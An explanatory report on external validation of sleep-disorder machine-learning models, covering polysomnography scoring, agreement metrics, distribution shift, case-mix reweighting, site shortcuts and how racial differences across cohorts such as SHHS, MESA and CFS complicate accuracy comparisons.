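# Testing a clinical machine-learning model on populations unlike its training data: race and sleep disorders

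## Sleep recordings, the models that read them, and what external validation means

External validation means testing a finished prediction model, unchanged, on data collected independently of its training data. This matters in medicine because a model trained on particular patients, clinics and equipment may be less accurate for other patients, who may be older, sicker or from racial groups that were rare in the training data. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and later data a distribution shift.

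Sleep medicine is a convenient field for studying the problem. Many hospitals and research studies have recorded people overnight with much the same sensors, and technicians have labelled the recordings under shared rules. The National Sleep Research Resource, a public American archive, hosts 36 datasets covering almost 53,000 people (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025, *SLEEPYLAND*). Each dataset comes from one or more cohorts, groups of people recruited and recorded under a single protocol. The cohorts differ in age, disease and racial mix, so a researcher can train a model on some and test it on others.

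### One night, from sensors to report

The reference test for sleep is polysomnography (PSG), an overnight recording of many body signals at once. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, describes the usual set-up. A technician attaches electrodes to the scalp to record brain activity (the electroencephalogram, EEG), beside the eyes to record eye movements (the electrooculogram, EOG), and to the chin and lower legs to record muscle tone. Another lead records the heart. Belts around the chest and abdomen measure breathing effort, sensors at the nose and mouth measure airflow, and a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Before lights out, the technician sends a known signal through every channel and has the patient move the eyes, jaw and feet to check that each sensor responds.

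Afterwards a technician scores the recording in 30-second pieces called epochs, about 960 in an eight-hour night. The technician labels each epoch with one stage, generally the one that fills most of it. When a person is awake with closed eyes, the recording typically shows a brain rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second. In N1, the transition into sleep, slower, weaker waves replace that rhythm and the eyes roll slowly. N2 is marked by short bursts called spindles and sharp waves called K-complexes. N3 is deep sleep, which the technician scores when large slow waves fill more than a fifth of the epoch. In REM sleep, the eyes move rapidly and the chin muscles relax.

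The technician also marks breathing events. An apnoea is a fall in airflow of at least 90% for at least ten seconds. It is obstructive if the person keeps trying to breathe against a closed throat, and central if the effort to breathe stops too. A hypopnoea is a partial reduction in airflow, of at least 30% for at least ten seconds, with either a 3% drop in blood oxygen or a brief arousal visible in the EEG. The apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI) is the number of apnoeas and hypopnoeas per hour of sleep. It is the main number in the report for anyone with suspected obstructive sleep apnoea (OSA), in which the upper airway repeatedly collapses during sleep. An AHI below 5 counts as no sleep apnoea, 5 to below 15 as mild, 15 to below 30 as moderate, and 30 or more as severe.

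The AHI depends on the scoring rules as well as on the patient. An alternative definition of hypopnoea requires a 4% drop in oxygen and does not count arousals. StatPearls notes that Medicare, the American public insurer, requires this definition. A patient with 126 events in seven hours of sleep has an AHI of 18. If 35 of those events are hypopnoeas that do not meet the stricter definition, the AHI falls to 13 and the diagnosis changes from moderate to mild. In the third version of its scoring manual, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2023) moved the 4% rule from "acceptable" to "optional". Older cohorts may have been scored with either definition.

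### Two kinds of model

A sleep-staging model does the technician's first job. In *U-Sleep*, Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2021) built a neural network that takes one EEG and one EOG channel and returns a stage for every 30 seconds of the night, within seconds on a laptop. They trained it on recordings that technicians had labelled. Dei Rossi and colleagues later retrained this design and two others on a larger collection, and combined the networks' predicted probabilities into an ensemble called SOMNUS. The model in *Holter-to-Sleep* (2026) needs only a single ECG lead, but uses coarser labels: wake, light sleep (N1 and N2 together), deep sleep and REM.

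Other models skip sleep staging and estimate the AHI from a signal that is cheap to record at home. Oximetry is an obvious choice because a blocked airway often makes blood oxygen dip. *Deep learning for obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis based on single channel oximetry* (Levy, Álvarez and colleagues, 2023) presented OxiNet, which takes one oxygen reading per second for up to seven hours. One branch of the network extracts short patterns such as individual dips, and another tracks how the signal changes over the night. The network outputs an estimated AHI, which is converted into a severity class using the usual cut-offs.

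A hypopnoea that ends in an arousal may leave little trace in the oxygen signal. An oximeter also does not record brain activity, so it cannot directly measure how long the wearer slept, which is the denominator of the AHI. Levy and colleagues took the start and end of sleep from the PSG, but they suggest that photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical recording of the pulse wave that an oximeter already makes, could provide these times in ordinary use.

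### Accuracy, kappa, macro-F1 and the ICC

Researchers judge both kinds of model against a reference label, normally the technician's. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of labels that match. Suppose a technician and a model each label 1,000 epochs as sleep or wake:

| | Model: sleep | Model: wake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician: sleep | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Technician: wake | 40 | 60 | 100 |
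| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

They agree on 860 + 60 epochs, so accuracy is 92%. That is only two percentage points higher than the accuracy of a model that labels every epoch as sleep. Such a model scores 90% because 90% of the night is sleep, but it never detects waking.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions:

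$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the product of the two scorers' shares for sleep, 0.9 × 0.9, plus the product of their shares for wake, 0.1 × 0.1, which makes 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. For the useless model, the observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

The gap can be just as wide with real data. Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, had ten experts mark breathing events in the same 50 recordings. Second by second, the experts agreed 94% of the time on whether an event was under way, but kappa (Fleiss's version, for more than two scorers) was only 0.32. The percentage is high because most of the night contains no event, which is easy to agree on.

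Technicians agree more on sleep stages, but not enough for their labels to be treated as fact. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) found a kappa of 0.71 among ten scorers from seven centres, and 0.41 for N1. Local habit seems to matter, since pairs from the same centre reached 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest kappa for any pair was 0.58. Three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.93. Nikkonen and colleagues warn against comparing kappas directly between datasets, because kappa depends on the recordings and the number of scorers as well as on skill.

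Disagreement between human scorers also affects a model's measured accuracy. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* treats agreement between experts as an upper bound for automatic scoring. This is reasonable when the reference is one technician, because a model can't predict that person's individual scoring habits. But a model can exceed this limit when the reference is a consensus. Dei Rossi and colleagues found that SOMNUS matched the pooled labels of five experts more closely than any one of the five did.

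Staging studies often report macro-F1 as well. For each stage, precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of that stage's epochs that the model labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally. In the table above, F1 is 0.96 for sleep and 0.60 for wake, so macro-F1 is 0.78; the useless model gets 0.47. The equal weighting matters in sleep data because some stages are much rarer than others. In the recordings that Nikkonen and colleagues used, N2 filled 43% of the epochs and N1 only 7%. A model that never labelled an epoch N1 would lose at most seven points of accuracy as a result, but its macro-F1 over the five stages could not exceed 0.8.

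Papers compute macro-F1 in different ways. Levy and colleagues average precision and recall over the classes, then combine the two averages. If a model detects 50 of 100 people with apnoea and correctly clears all 50 healthy people, averaging the F1 scores of the two classes gives 0.67, while the formula in Levy and colleagues gives 0.75. Pooling also changes the score. On one American cohort, SOMNUS scored 0.75 when Dei Rossi and colleagues averaged over individual recordings and 0.79 when they pooled all the epochs. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come only from how they calculated the score.

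The AHI is a number and not a category, and for numbers the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares the real differences between people with the differences between the two sets of measurements. The version that Levy and colleagues use is

$$ICC = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (O-1)\,MS_E + O\,(MS_O - MS_E)/n}$$

where $MS_I$ is the variation between people, $MS_O$ the variation between observers (here the PSG and the model), $MS_E$ the leftover error, $O$ the number of observers and $n$ the number of people. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when a model is consistently too high or too low. If three people have true AHIs of 5, 15 and 25 and a model returns 15, 25 and 35, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is 0.67. The error moves two of the three into a different severity class.

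Scorers can reach a high ICC and still give many people different diagnoses. In the study by Pitkänen and colleagues, ten experts reached an ICC of 0.93 on the AHI, but all ten agreed on the severity class of only 34% of the people, partly because 22% of the AHIs lay within one event per hour of a cut-off.

### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses people held out from the dataset that supplied the training data. It shows whether the model has learned patterns that hold for new people from that source or has only fitted the quirks of its training examples (overfitting). The test set must be independent of the training set. Perslev and colleagues split their datasets by person or by family, so that nobody in the test set had another night's recording, or a close relative, in the training set.

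External validation tests a model on people from a different source than its training data. The researcher applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it, and measures its error (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). What the result means depends on who the new people are. If they resemble the training population, a good score shows that the model's accuracy was not peculiar to one sample or one team's data collection. Riley and colleagues call this reproducibility. A researcher may instead choose a population because it differs, for instance by testing a model built on middle-aged volunteers on elderly clinic patients. This tests transportability, and Riley and colleagues expect that performance will often change, because the mix of patients changes and the measurements may relate differently to the disease.

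Papers use these terms differently. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* makes the same distinction between similar and different populations, whereas Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, link reproducibility to internal tests and transferability to external ones. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also links external validation to transportability, but denies that one favourable result justifies calling a model "externally valid". Readers can therefore learn little from the phrase "externally validated" unless they know how much the test population differed from the training population. That difference is often unplanned. Riley and colleagues observe that most external validations use whatever data are convenient.

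Many models are never externally validated. In a keyword search by Alpers and Westphal, 13.9% of the 2025 abstracts on clinical prediction models described an attempt at external validation, the highest share since their series began in 2001. They also read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, and found that in 18.9% of them it was only planned as future work.

Alpers and Westphal report that external scores are generally lower than internal ones. In sleep staging, the gap ranges from large to nonexistent. Perslev and colleagues trained U-Sleep on parts of 13 datasets. Its mean F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 on held-out people from those datasets, and from 0.73 to 0.82 on eight datasets that had played no part in its development. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained a network on a single large cohort and found that it came close to its more broadly trained counterpart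 only on that cohort and failed on the others, which an internal test would not have shown.

*Holter-to-Sleep* reported a higher kappa on its external cohort (0.744) than internally (0.701). This doesn't show that the model works better on unfamiliar populations, because the external cohort had a mean age of about 42, at least two decades below the three training cohorts, and younger adults may be easier to stage.

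### What a race label records

Some external tests compare racial groups, using the definition of race chosen by the study that collected the data. A race label records a social category, usually one that the participant picked from a short list, and the lists differ between studies. One American study may offer Hispanic as an alternative to Black and white, while another asks about Hispanic origin in a separate question, so the same person could have different labels in two datasets.

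Skin pigment and ancestry both correlate with the race label, but neither is the same as it. Skin pigment can be measured with instruments, and it varies widely among people who share a label. Melanin absorbs light, so pigment can disturb an optical sensor such as an oximeter, but it can't affect an EEG in this way. Geneticists estimate ancestry from DNA, and a single label covers people of very mixed ancestry.

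Access to care, which depends on insurance, money, distance and a doctor's readiness to refer, affects who reaches a sleep clinic and how ill they are by then. Two groups in a clinical dataset can therefore differ in severity even if no biological difference causes it. Body weight also matters because heavier people are more likely to have apnoea. If one racial group in a cohort is heavier on average, and a model makes larger errors at high AHIs, its errors will differ by race even though race doesn't cause them.

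Better sensors might close an accuracy gap caused by skin pigment, but they would not help with one caused by weight. A gap caused by weight should shrink when researchers compare people of similar weight and severity. Levy and colleagues suggest pigment as an explanation for OxiNet's lower accuracy in some groups, but they grouped people by recorded ethnicity, which is not enough to separate the effect of pigment from the effects of other factors correlated with ethnicity.

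## How a change of population changes a model's measured accuracy

A model's score on a new cohort depends on the model, the people in the cohort, the equipment that recorded them and the rules technicians used to label the recordings. A change in any one of these can change the score, though in practice several usually change at once.

### Five ways in which cohorts differ

Let $X$ be the recorded signals and $Y$ the reference label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of signals and label in a cohort. It splits into factors in two ways:

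$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Here $P(Y\mid X)$, the quantity a model estimates, is the probability of a label given the signals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the distribution shifts that affect medical images by which part of this structure changes. The scheme also suits sleep recordings.

In a population shift, only $P(X)$ changes. For example, a new cohort may contain more people with an irregular heartbeat. A sleep-staging model that uses the ECG then receives unusual traces more often, but any given trace still corresponds to the same sleep stage. In a prevalence shift, $P(Y)$ changes because some labels become more common, as when a model moves from a community study to a sleep clinic, where more people have severe apnoea.

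The relation between signals and labels can also change. If hypopnoeas that barely lower the blood oxygen are more common in a new cohort than in the training data, the same oxygen trace will correspond to a higher AHI, and an oximetry model will underestimate the AHI. Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for cases where the same condition produces different signals, so that $P(X\mid Y)$ changes.

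An acquisition shift comes from the sensor. *Inter-database validation of a deep learning approach for automatic sleep scoring* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2021) lists electrode positions, sampling rates and amplification among the differences between sleep databases. Mains electricity also leaves interference at 50 Hz in European recordings and at 60 Hz in North American ones. The effect of skin pigment on an oximeter is also an acquisition shift. An annotation shift comes from the person or rule that produces the label, for instance when two cohorts use different definitions of hypopnoea.

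These categories overlap, because a change in prevalence alone can also change $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose that a certain pattern of oxygen dips appears in 60% of people with severe apnoea and in 20% of everyone else. In a cohort with 10% severe cases, 25% of the people who show the pattern have severe apnoea. In a cohort with 40% severe cases, 67% do.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) draws a general rule from this. If the condition causes the signals, as apnoea causes oxygen dips, a change in case mix doesn't affect discrimination, the model's ability to rank sick people above healthy ones. But it does disrupt calibration, so a model that gives everyone with the pattern a 25% risk is now badly wrong. If the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts future disease from risk factors, calibration holds and discrimination changes.

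Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman trained a separate staging model on each of six public databases, and their results show how hard it is to tell the five shifts apart afterwards. Kappa averaged 0.80 on held-out recordings from the same database and 0.54 on the other databases. The second average was 0.62 when the models trained elsewhere voted on each epoch of a database's recordings. The databases differed in equipment, scorers and the people recorded, who included Dutch clinic patients, healthy volunteers and people in a trial of a sleeping drug. Some of the fall may come from the scorers alone, because experts from different centres often label the same recording differently.

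*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found that all five types of shift were relevant to a single external test. Prevalence, for example, differed greatly between datasets. In the test set from the original hospital, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

### The case-mix calculation

Case mix is the one source of change that needs nothing more than arithmetic. Suppose that a staging model labels 82% of epochs correctly in people without severe apnoea and 70% in people with it. In a cohort with 10% severe cases, its accuracy is

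$$0.90 \times 82 + 0.10 \times 70 = 80.8\%$$

and in a cohort with 40% severe cases it is

$$0.60 \times 82 + 0.40 \times 70 = 77.2\%$$

The score has dropped by 3.6 points, though the model performs no worse on any individual patient. A researcher who trained the model in the clinic and tested it in the community would see the score rise by 3.6 points.

Kappa also changes with the case mix, and not always in the same direction as accuracy. If people in the sleep–wake example of the previous section are awake for 30% of the night instead of 10%, and the model detects each state as well as before, accuracy falls from 92% to 85% while kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.61.

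To remove the effect of case mix, a researcher can calculate the accuracy within each stratum of the external cohort (here, severe and not severe) and then average these figures using the internal cohort's proportions. In the example this gives 80.8% again, so the whole drop disappears. Suppose instead that the model is less accurate within the strata of the new cohort, at 80% and 62%. The raw external accuracy is then 72.8%, 8 points below the internal one. Reweighting raises it to 78.2%, which removes 5.4 points of the drop and leaves 2.6.

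Reweighting by severity is valid only if people in the same stratum are alike in whatever else makes them hard to classify. "Severe" covers both an AHI of 31 and an AHI of 90, and if the clinic's severe patients are mostly near 90, reweighting will not remove all of the case-mix effect. Both cohorts must also define the strata the same way. If one counts hypopnoeas more strictly, its severe group will be sicker.

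Each stratum must also contain enough people. Suppose an internal test set has 1,000 people, of whom 100 have severe apnoea. Reweighting it to match the clinic, where 40% of patients have severe apnoea, means giving each severe case six times the weight of anyone else. The resulting average is only about as precise as one from 500 people.

A researcher who wants to match on several traits at once may have only another team's published averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) describes how to reweight individuals to match them. In its simulations, the estimates were good when the weighting model was right, but became biased when the two populations differed in a combination of traits that the weights left out. For instance, matching the average age and the share of women does not guarantee the right number of older women. With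 a wrong weighting model, the 95% confidence intervals also no longer had 95% coverage.

The most serious mistake is to reweight for a change in the patients when the change is in the sensor. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They lowered the recorded activity in one test by including more customers who really were inactive, and in another by setting the records of a random half of customers to zero, as a broken database might. They estimated the model's F1 on the changed data by reweighting older, labelled data.

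When the customers really changed, the reweighted estimate of F1 was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that F1 had not changed. When the records were faulty, reweighting was off by 0.16, and assuming no change was off by only 0.09. The reweighted data were full of inactive people who were likely to leave, but most of the people with zeroed records were as active as before.

An oximeter that averages its readings over a longer interval could cause the same problem in a sleep study. It would smooth out short dips in oxygen, making a cohort of patients with severe disease look like a mild one. Reweighting on the oxygen signal would then correct for a difference in severity that came only from the oximeter.

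### Splitting a drop into parts

In the example above, reweighting attributed 5.4 of the 8 lost points to case mix. A researcher could equally start from the internal cohort and change its proportions first, keeping the internal accuracies of 82% and 70%. Case mix then accounts for 3.6 points, and the model's poorer performance within the strata accounts for the other 4.4. Both calculations are valid. The share attributed to case mix depends on which change comes first, because the change in case mix lowers accuracy more if the model is already bad at severe cases.

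Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing both populations with a third, which contains the kinds of people that are common in both. Let $P$ be the training population, $Q$ the new one and $S$ the shared one. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error on people with features $x$ in the two real populations. Then the increase in error is

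$$\begin{aligned} E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] ={}& \left(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\right) \\ &+ E_S[R_Q-R_P] \\ &+ \left(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\right) \end{aligned}$$

The first line on the right is the cost of meeting more of the hard cases that the training data already contained. The second is the cost of a changed relation between features and labels, measured on the same mix of people. The third is the cost of meeting people who were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues define the shared population by the density

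$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are high. Nobody has to estimate these densities directly. A second model, the domain classifier, learns to guess from $x$ which population a person came from. Each training person then gets a weight equal to the estimated probability of belonging to the new population, and each new person gets the reverse. People whom the classifier can't place with confidence therefore count most.

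For the apnoea example, the shared population has 18% severe cases, and the three terms are 1.0, 3.1 and 3.9 points. The first and third together are the effect of changed inputs. Other methods divide the same 8 points differently:

| Method | Changed case mix | Changed performance within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Change the case mix first | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Change the case mix last | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
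| Shared population (Cai and colleagues) | 4.9 | 3.1 |

A published split is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which method produced it.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on shifts with a known cause. They trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people are better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between features and employment, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two kinds of changed input. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all ages. The method correctly attributed almost the entire drop, 17.2 points, to inputs rare or absent in training.

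A model's accuracy can fall much more in one group than it does on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, then looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. It uses the first ordering in the table, but within subgroups.

In one case, Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a hospital that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. Their method flagged the number of emergency visits both as an input that had changed and as one whose relation to readmission had changed. They then found that the two hospitals' data teams had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, the changed inputs no longer caused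 a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup. This is encouraging for external validation, because part of the apparent difference between patients was a repairable fault in the data.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the scanner from the effect of the person who labels the scan, a distinction that also matters in sleep medicine. The study's models outline brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. When models trained on one expert's outlines were tested on another's, the labelling accounted for 7.4 points of the drop in performance on average and the images for 1.6. When models were tested on a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5 points and the labelling for 2.6. The direction makes sense, but the spread across comparisons was larger than the average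 in every case (7.4 ± 8.9, for example), and the study had only 53 patients. The method also requires researchers to supply a causal diagram. The one used here has no separate term for a change in patients, so the method would probably attribute the effect of sicker patients at a new centre to the images.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that infinitely many changes could turn one population's data into another's, and that the data alone can't identify which one occurred.

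### When the populations barely overlap

All of these comparisons need people who could have come from either population. If a researcher trains a model on adults over 50 and tests it on children, the training data contains no children whose error could serve as a baseline. Cai and colleagues state that their split is invalid without any overlap. With a little overlap, the formula still produces numbers, but they depend on a few atypical people, and the third term may contain nearly all of the drop. A researcher can't tell from that term whether children are harder cases for the model or whether the same signals mean something different in children.

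Sleep recordings make this problem worse. If the domain classifier sees the raw signals, it may separate two cohorts by their mains interference alone and find almost no overlap, even if the patients are very similar. With Cai and colleagues' method, the researcher can compare people on a shorter list of features, such as age, sex and AHI, which restores the overlap. But the middle term then includes the effect of every difference the list leaves out, including the sensors and the scorers, so it no longer measures only a changed relation between signals and labels.

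The method also works only for metrics that average a score over cases, such as accuracy. It does not work for kappa or macro-F1 calculated over a whole cohort. An F1 score calculated for each night and then averaged would qualify if the researcher treats each night as a case.

When the populations overlap poorly, a range may be more honest than a single accuracy estimate. *ODD* (2025) estimates a lower limit for accuracy on unlabelled data from a new population. It trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the original model on the training population and disagree with it as much as possible on the new one. The more the critic can disagree, the lower the limit. An earlier method, Dis², let the critic disagree even about cases that resembled the training data, so its limits were too low. *ODD* restricts disagreement where the populations overlap. Where they do not, the limit stays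 low, which is reasonable because the training data contain little information about such people.

### A kappa that rose

*Holter-to-Sleep*, an ECG-based sleep staging study, reported a kappa of 0.701 on its internal test set and 0.744 on the external Cleveland Family Study. Several differences between the two populations could lie behind the higher external score. The Cleveland participants were younger and heavier, and more of them were women. They also had fewer breathing events, with a mean AHI of 12 against 20 in the internal test set, and spent 21% of their sleep in N3 against 14%. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, warn that an external score can rise simply because the new site has more of an easy type of case.

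In an appendix, *Holter-to-Sleep* also reports results for separate models, each trained and tested within a single cohort. Kappa was 0.792 in the Cleveland cohort and 0.788 in MrOS, a study of older men, but only 0.518 in MESA and 0.486 in the Sleep Heart Health Study. The researchers suggest that heart disease makes the ECG harder to interpret in the last two.

The internal score of 0.701 therefore comes from a pool in which almost two thirds of the recordings are from difficult cohorts, while the external score comes from an easy cohort. The external score is 0.043 above the pooled internal score but 0.048 below that of a model trained on Cleveland data. For detecting breathing events, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random epoch with an event above one without, was 0.787 internally and 0.785 externally. The Cleveland-trained model reached 0.841,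 so the similar internal and external scores are not evidence of stable performance.

The Cleveland cohort consists of families, and the researchers split it by recording, so relatives could fall on both sides of the split and raise the benchmark score of 0.792. They also used this cohort to compare design choices, such as how many neighbouring epochs to feed the network, so the external cohort was not completely new to the project, even though the final model did not train on it.

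The internal score may also be too high. *Automatic sleep stage classification with deep residual networks in a mixed-cohort setting* (Olesen, Jennum and colleagues, 2020) describes MrOS as 2,907 first recordings and 1,026 follow-ups. *Holter-to-Sleep* used 3,495 MrOS recordings, so at least 588 were follow-ups, and the same man could be in both the training and test sets. Lasko and colleagues describe the same error in an early version of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model whose developers split the data by image rather than by patient.

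The published confidence intervals (0.700 to 0.702 internally) are too narrow because the researchers resampled 30-second epochs as if each were independent, even though hundreds of epochs come from each sleeper. Resampling people would give wider intervals. On balance, the model seems to have transferred to the Cleveland cohort with a modest loss in performance.

### Shortcuts through the equipment

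A model can also get a high internal score by identifying where a recording was made, which researchers call a shortcut. Suppose a team pools data from 100 people at a sleep clinic, 80 of whom have severe apnoea, and 100 people in a community study, 10 of whom do. The two sites use different amplifiers. A model that uses no breathing data, and labels everyone recorded on the clinic's amplifier as severe and everyone else as not severe, correctly classifies 80 people from the clinic and 90 from the community study. Its accuracy is 85% and its kappa is 0.70.

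An internal test would not reveal the shortcut, because the link between amplifier and disease is the same in people held out from the same two sites. If another community study with 10% severe cases uses the clinic's amplifier, the model will label everyone severe and its accuracy will be 10%. But an external test can also miss the shortcut if the new site has the same equipment and case mix as the clinic.

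Sleep recordings differ in many ways that could form such a signature. Dei Rossi and colleagues list cohorts with different sampling rates, and several whose hardware filtered out slow waves below 0.15 cycles per second. In one cohort, the eye-movement channel has only 50 samples per second, so it can't represent anything faster than 25 cycles per second. Converting it to a higher rate later doesn't restore the missing frequencies, and a network could learn to recognise their absence.

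These differences show only that sleep models could rely on such marks, not that they do. Lasko and colleagues report that a powerful model can identify the site of origin in multi-site medical data, even from the pixels of an X-ray, and use it for prediction. The risk is probably greater for a model that gives each person a severity class than for one that stages sleep. Almost every night contains both sleep and waking, so knowing the hospital helps little in predicting the stage of any one epoch, but it may help a great deal in predicting a patient's severity.

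One simple check is to score each site separately. In the example, the shortcut model gives everyone at a site the same label, so its kappa is zero in both the clinic and the community study, although its pooled kappa is 0.70. Another check is to leave one cohort out of training and test on it. Olesen and colleagues did this with five sleep cohorts and 15,684 recordings. They also trained on one cohort at a time, which gave inconsistent results on the others.

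Accuracy also rose from 0.788 with two training cohorts to 0.821 with four. This is weaker evidence that variety helps than it seems, because the test set contained people from all five cohorts. Adding a cohort to the training data therefore turned another part of the test set from external to internal.

Removing every trace of the site from the data may not help. Lasko and colleagues expect it to reduce accuracy, perhaps by a lot, because site-specific patterns are so common in clinical data. They also note that doctors use such information themselves. For example, a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

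## Choosing and preparing the test cohorts

Before running an external test, a researcher has to choose the cohorts, check that the model's training data includes none of their members, make the labels comparable and decide which recordings to leave out. Each step can raise or lower the score without any change to the model.

### The main cohorts

The National Sleep Research Resource (NSRR), the archive that holds many of the public sleep cohorts, opened in 2014. It supplies overnight signals along with participants' age, sex, race label, weight, medical history and medication. The original studies coded these variables differently, so the archive keeps a central dictionary that links each study's variables to shared terms, as *Query-constraint-based mining of association rules for exploratory analysis of clinical datasets* explains. *Transparent artificial intelligence-enabled interpretable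 and interactive sleep apnea assessment* reports that the archive typically grants access within two weeks. That study used the same four NSRR cohorts as Levy and colleagues. These four recur throughout the field and come first in the table.

| Cohort | Recordings | Years | Typical age | Typical AHI or diagnosis | Race label | Setting | Staging rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS (first visit) | 5,793 | 1995–98 | 63 | 9.5 | Mostly white | Home | Older rules |
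| MESA | 2,056 | 2010–12 | 68 | 14.3 | 36% white, 28% Black, 24% Hispanic, 12% Chinese American | Home | AASM |
| CFS | 728 | 2001–06 | 43 | 4.0 | 59% Black | Laboratory | AASM |
| MrOS | 3,937 | From 2003 | 76 | 17.0 | Mostly white | Home | AASM |
| Valladolid | 369 | 2013–15 | 57 | 33.9 | Not reported | Hospital | AASM |
| CAP | 108 | Published 2001 | – | Healthy, insomnia, other disorders | Not reported | Laboratory | Older rules |
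| Bern registry | Several thousand | – | – | Wide range of sleep disorders | Not reported | Hospital | AASM |
| DREAMT | 100 | Published 2024 | – | Sleep-clinic patients | Described as diverse | Laboratory | AASM |

Each study's purpose determined who took part. The Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS) and the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) investigated heart disease, the Osteoporotic Fractures in Men Study (MrOS) recruited men aged 65 and over, and the Cleveland Family Study (CFS) examined how strongly sleep apnoea runs in families. The Valladolid patients came to a Spanish hospital with suspected breathing disorders, and 78 of them also had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which can lower blood oxygen at night without apnoea. CAP comes from an Italian sleep centre and the Bern registry from a Swiss university hospital. *Addressing Wearable Sleep Tracking Inequity*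 (2024) introduced DREAMT, whose participants wore a smartwatch during PSG at the Duke Sleep Disorders Center.

Most figures for the first five cohorts come from Levy and colleagues. They label the ages and AHIs as means with standard deviations, but the values look more like medians with interquartile ranges. For CFS, they give an age of 43 ± 33 and an AHI of 4.0, whereas *Holter-to-Sleep* reports a mean AHI of 12. Both AHIs can be right if 4.0 is a median, because a few people with very severe apnoea raise the mean. Levy and colleagues also date MESA to 2000–02, when the parent study enrolled its participants, but the sleep recordings were made about ten years later.

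### Telling the differences apart

CFS differs from SHHS in more than race, which complicates using it to test whether a model trained on mostly white people works for Black people. People in CFS are typically 20 years younger than those in SHHS and have fewer than half as many breathing events per hour. They slept in a laboratory instead of at home, wore a different model of oximeter, and joined the study as families. According to *To advance sleep science, let's study change*, the study evaluated 361 families four times over 16 years. The public recordings cover only some of these families.

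Suppose a model is 80% accurate on home recordings and 74% accurate on laboratory recordings, whatever the person's race. It will score 80% on SHHS and 74% on CFS, and a researcher who compares only these totals may attribute the six-point difference to race. Splitting CFS by race label would reveal the mistake, because the model would score 74% in both groups.

Adding more cohorts helps less than one might expect. If $m_c$ is the model's score on cohort $c$, and $d_{c1}, \dots, d_{ck}$ describe how that cohort differs from the training data, the simplest possible account of the scores is

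$$m_c = b_0 + b_1 d_{c1} + b_2 d_{c2} + \dots + b_k d_{ck}$$

With $C$ scores, a researcher can estimate at most $C-1$ effects besides the baseline $b_0$. Levy and colleagues report six scores, including one from the second SHHS visit, so these overall scores can separate at most five effects. But their test sets differ in nine ways: race, age, sex, severity, lung disease, setting, oximeter, technicians and decade.

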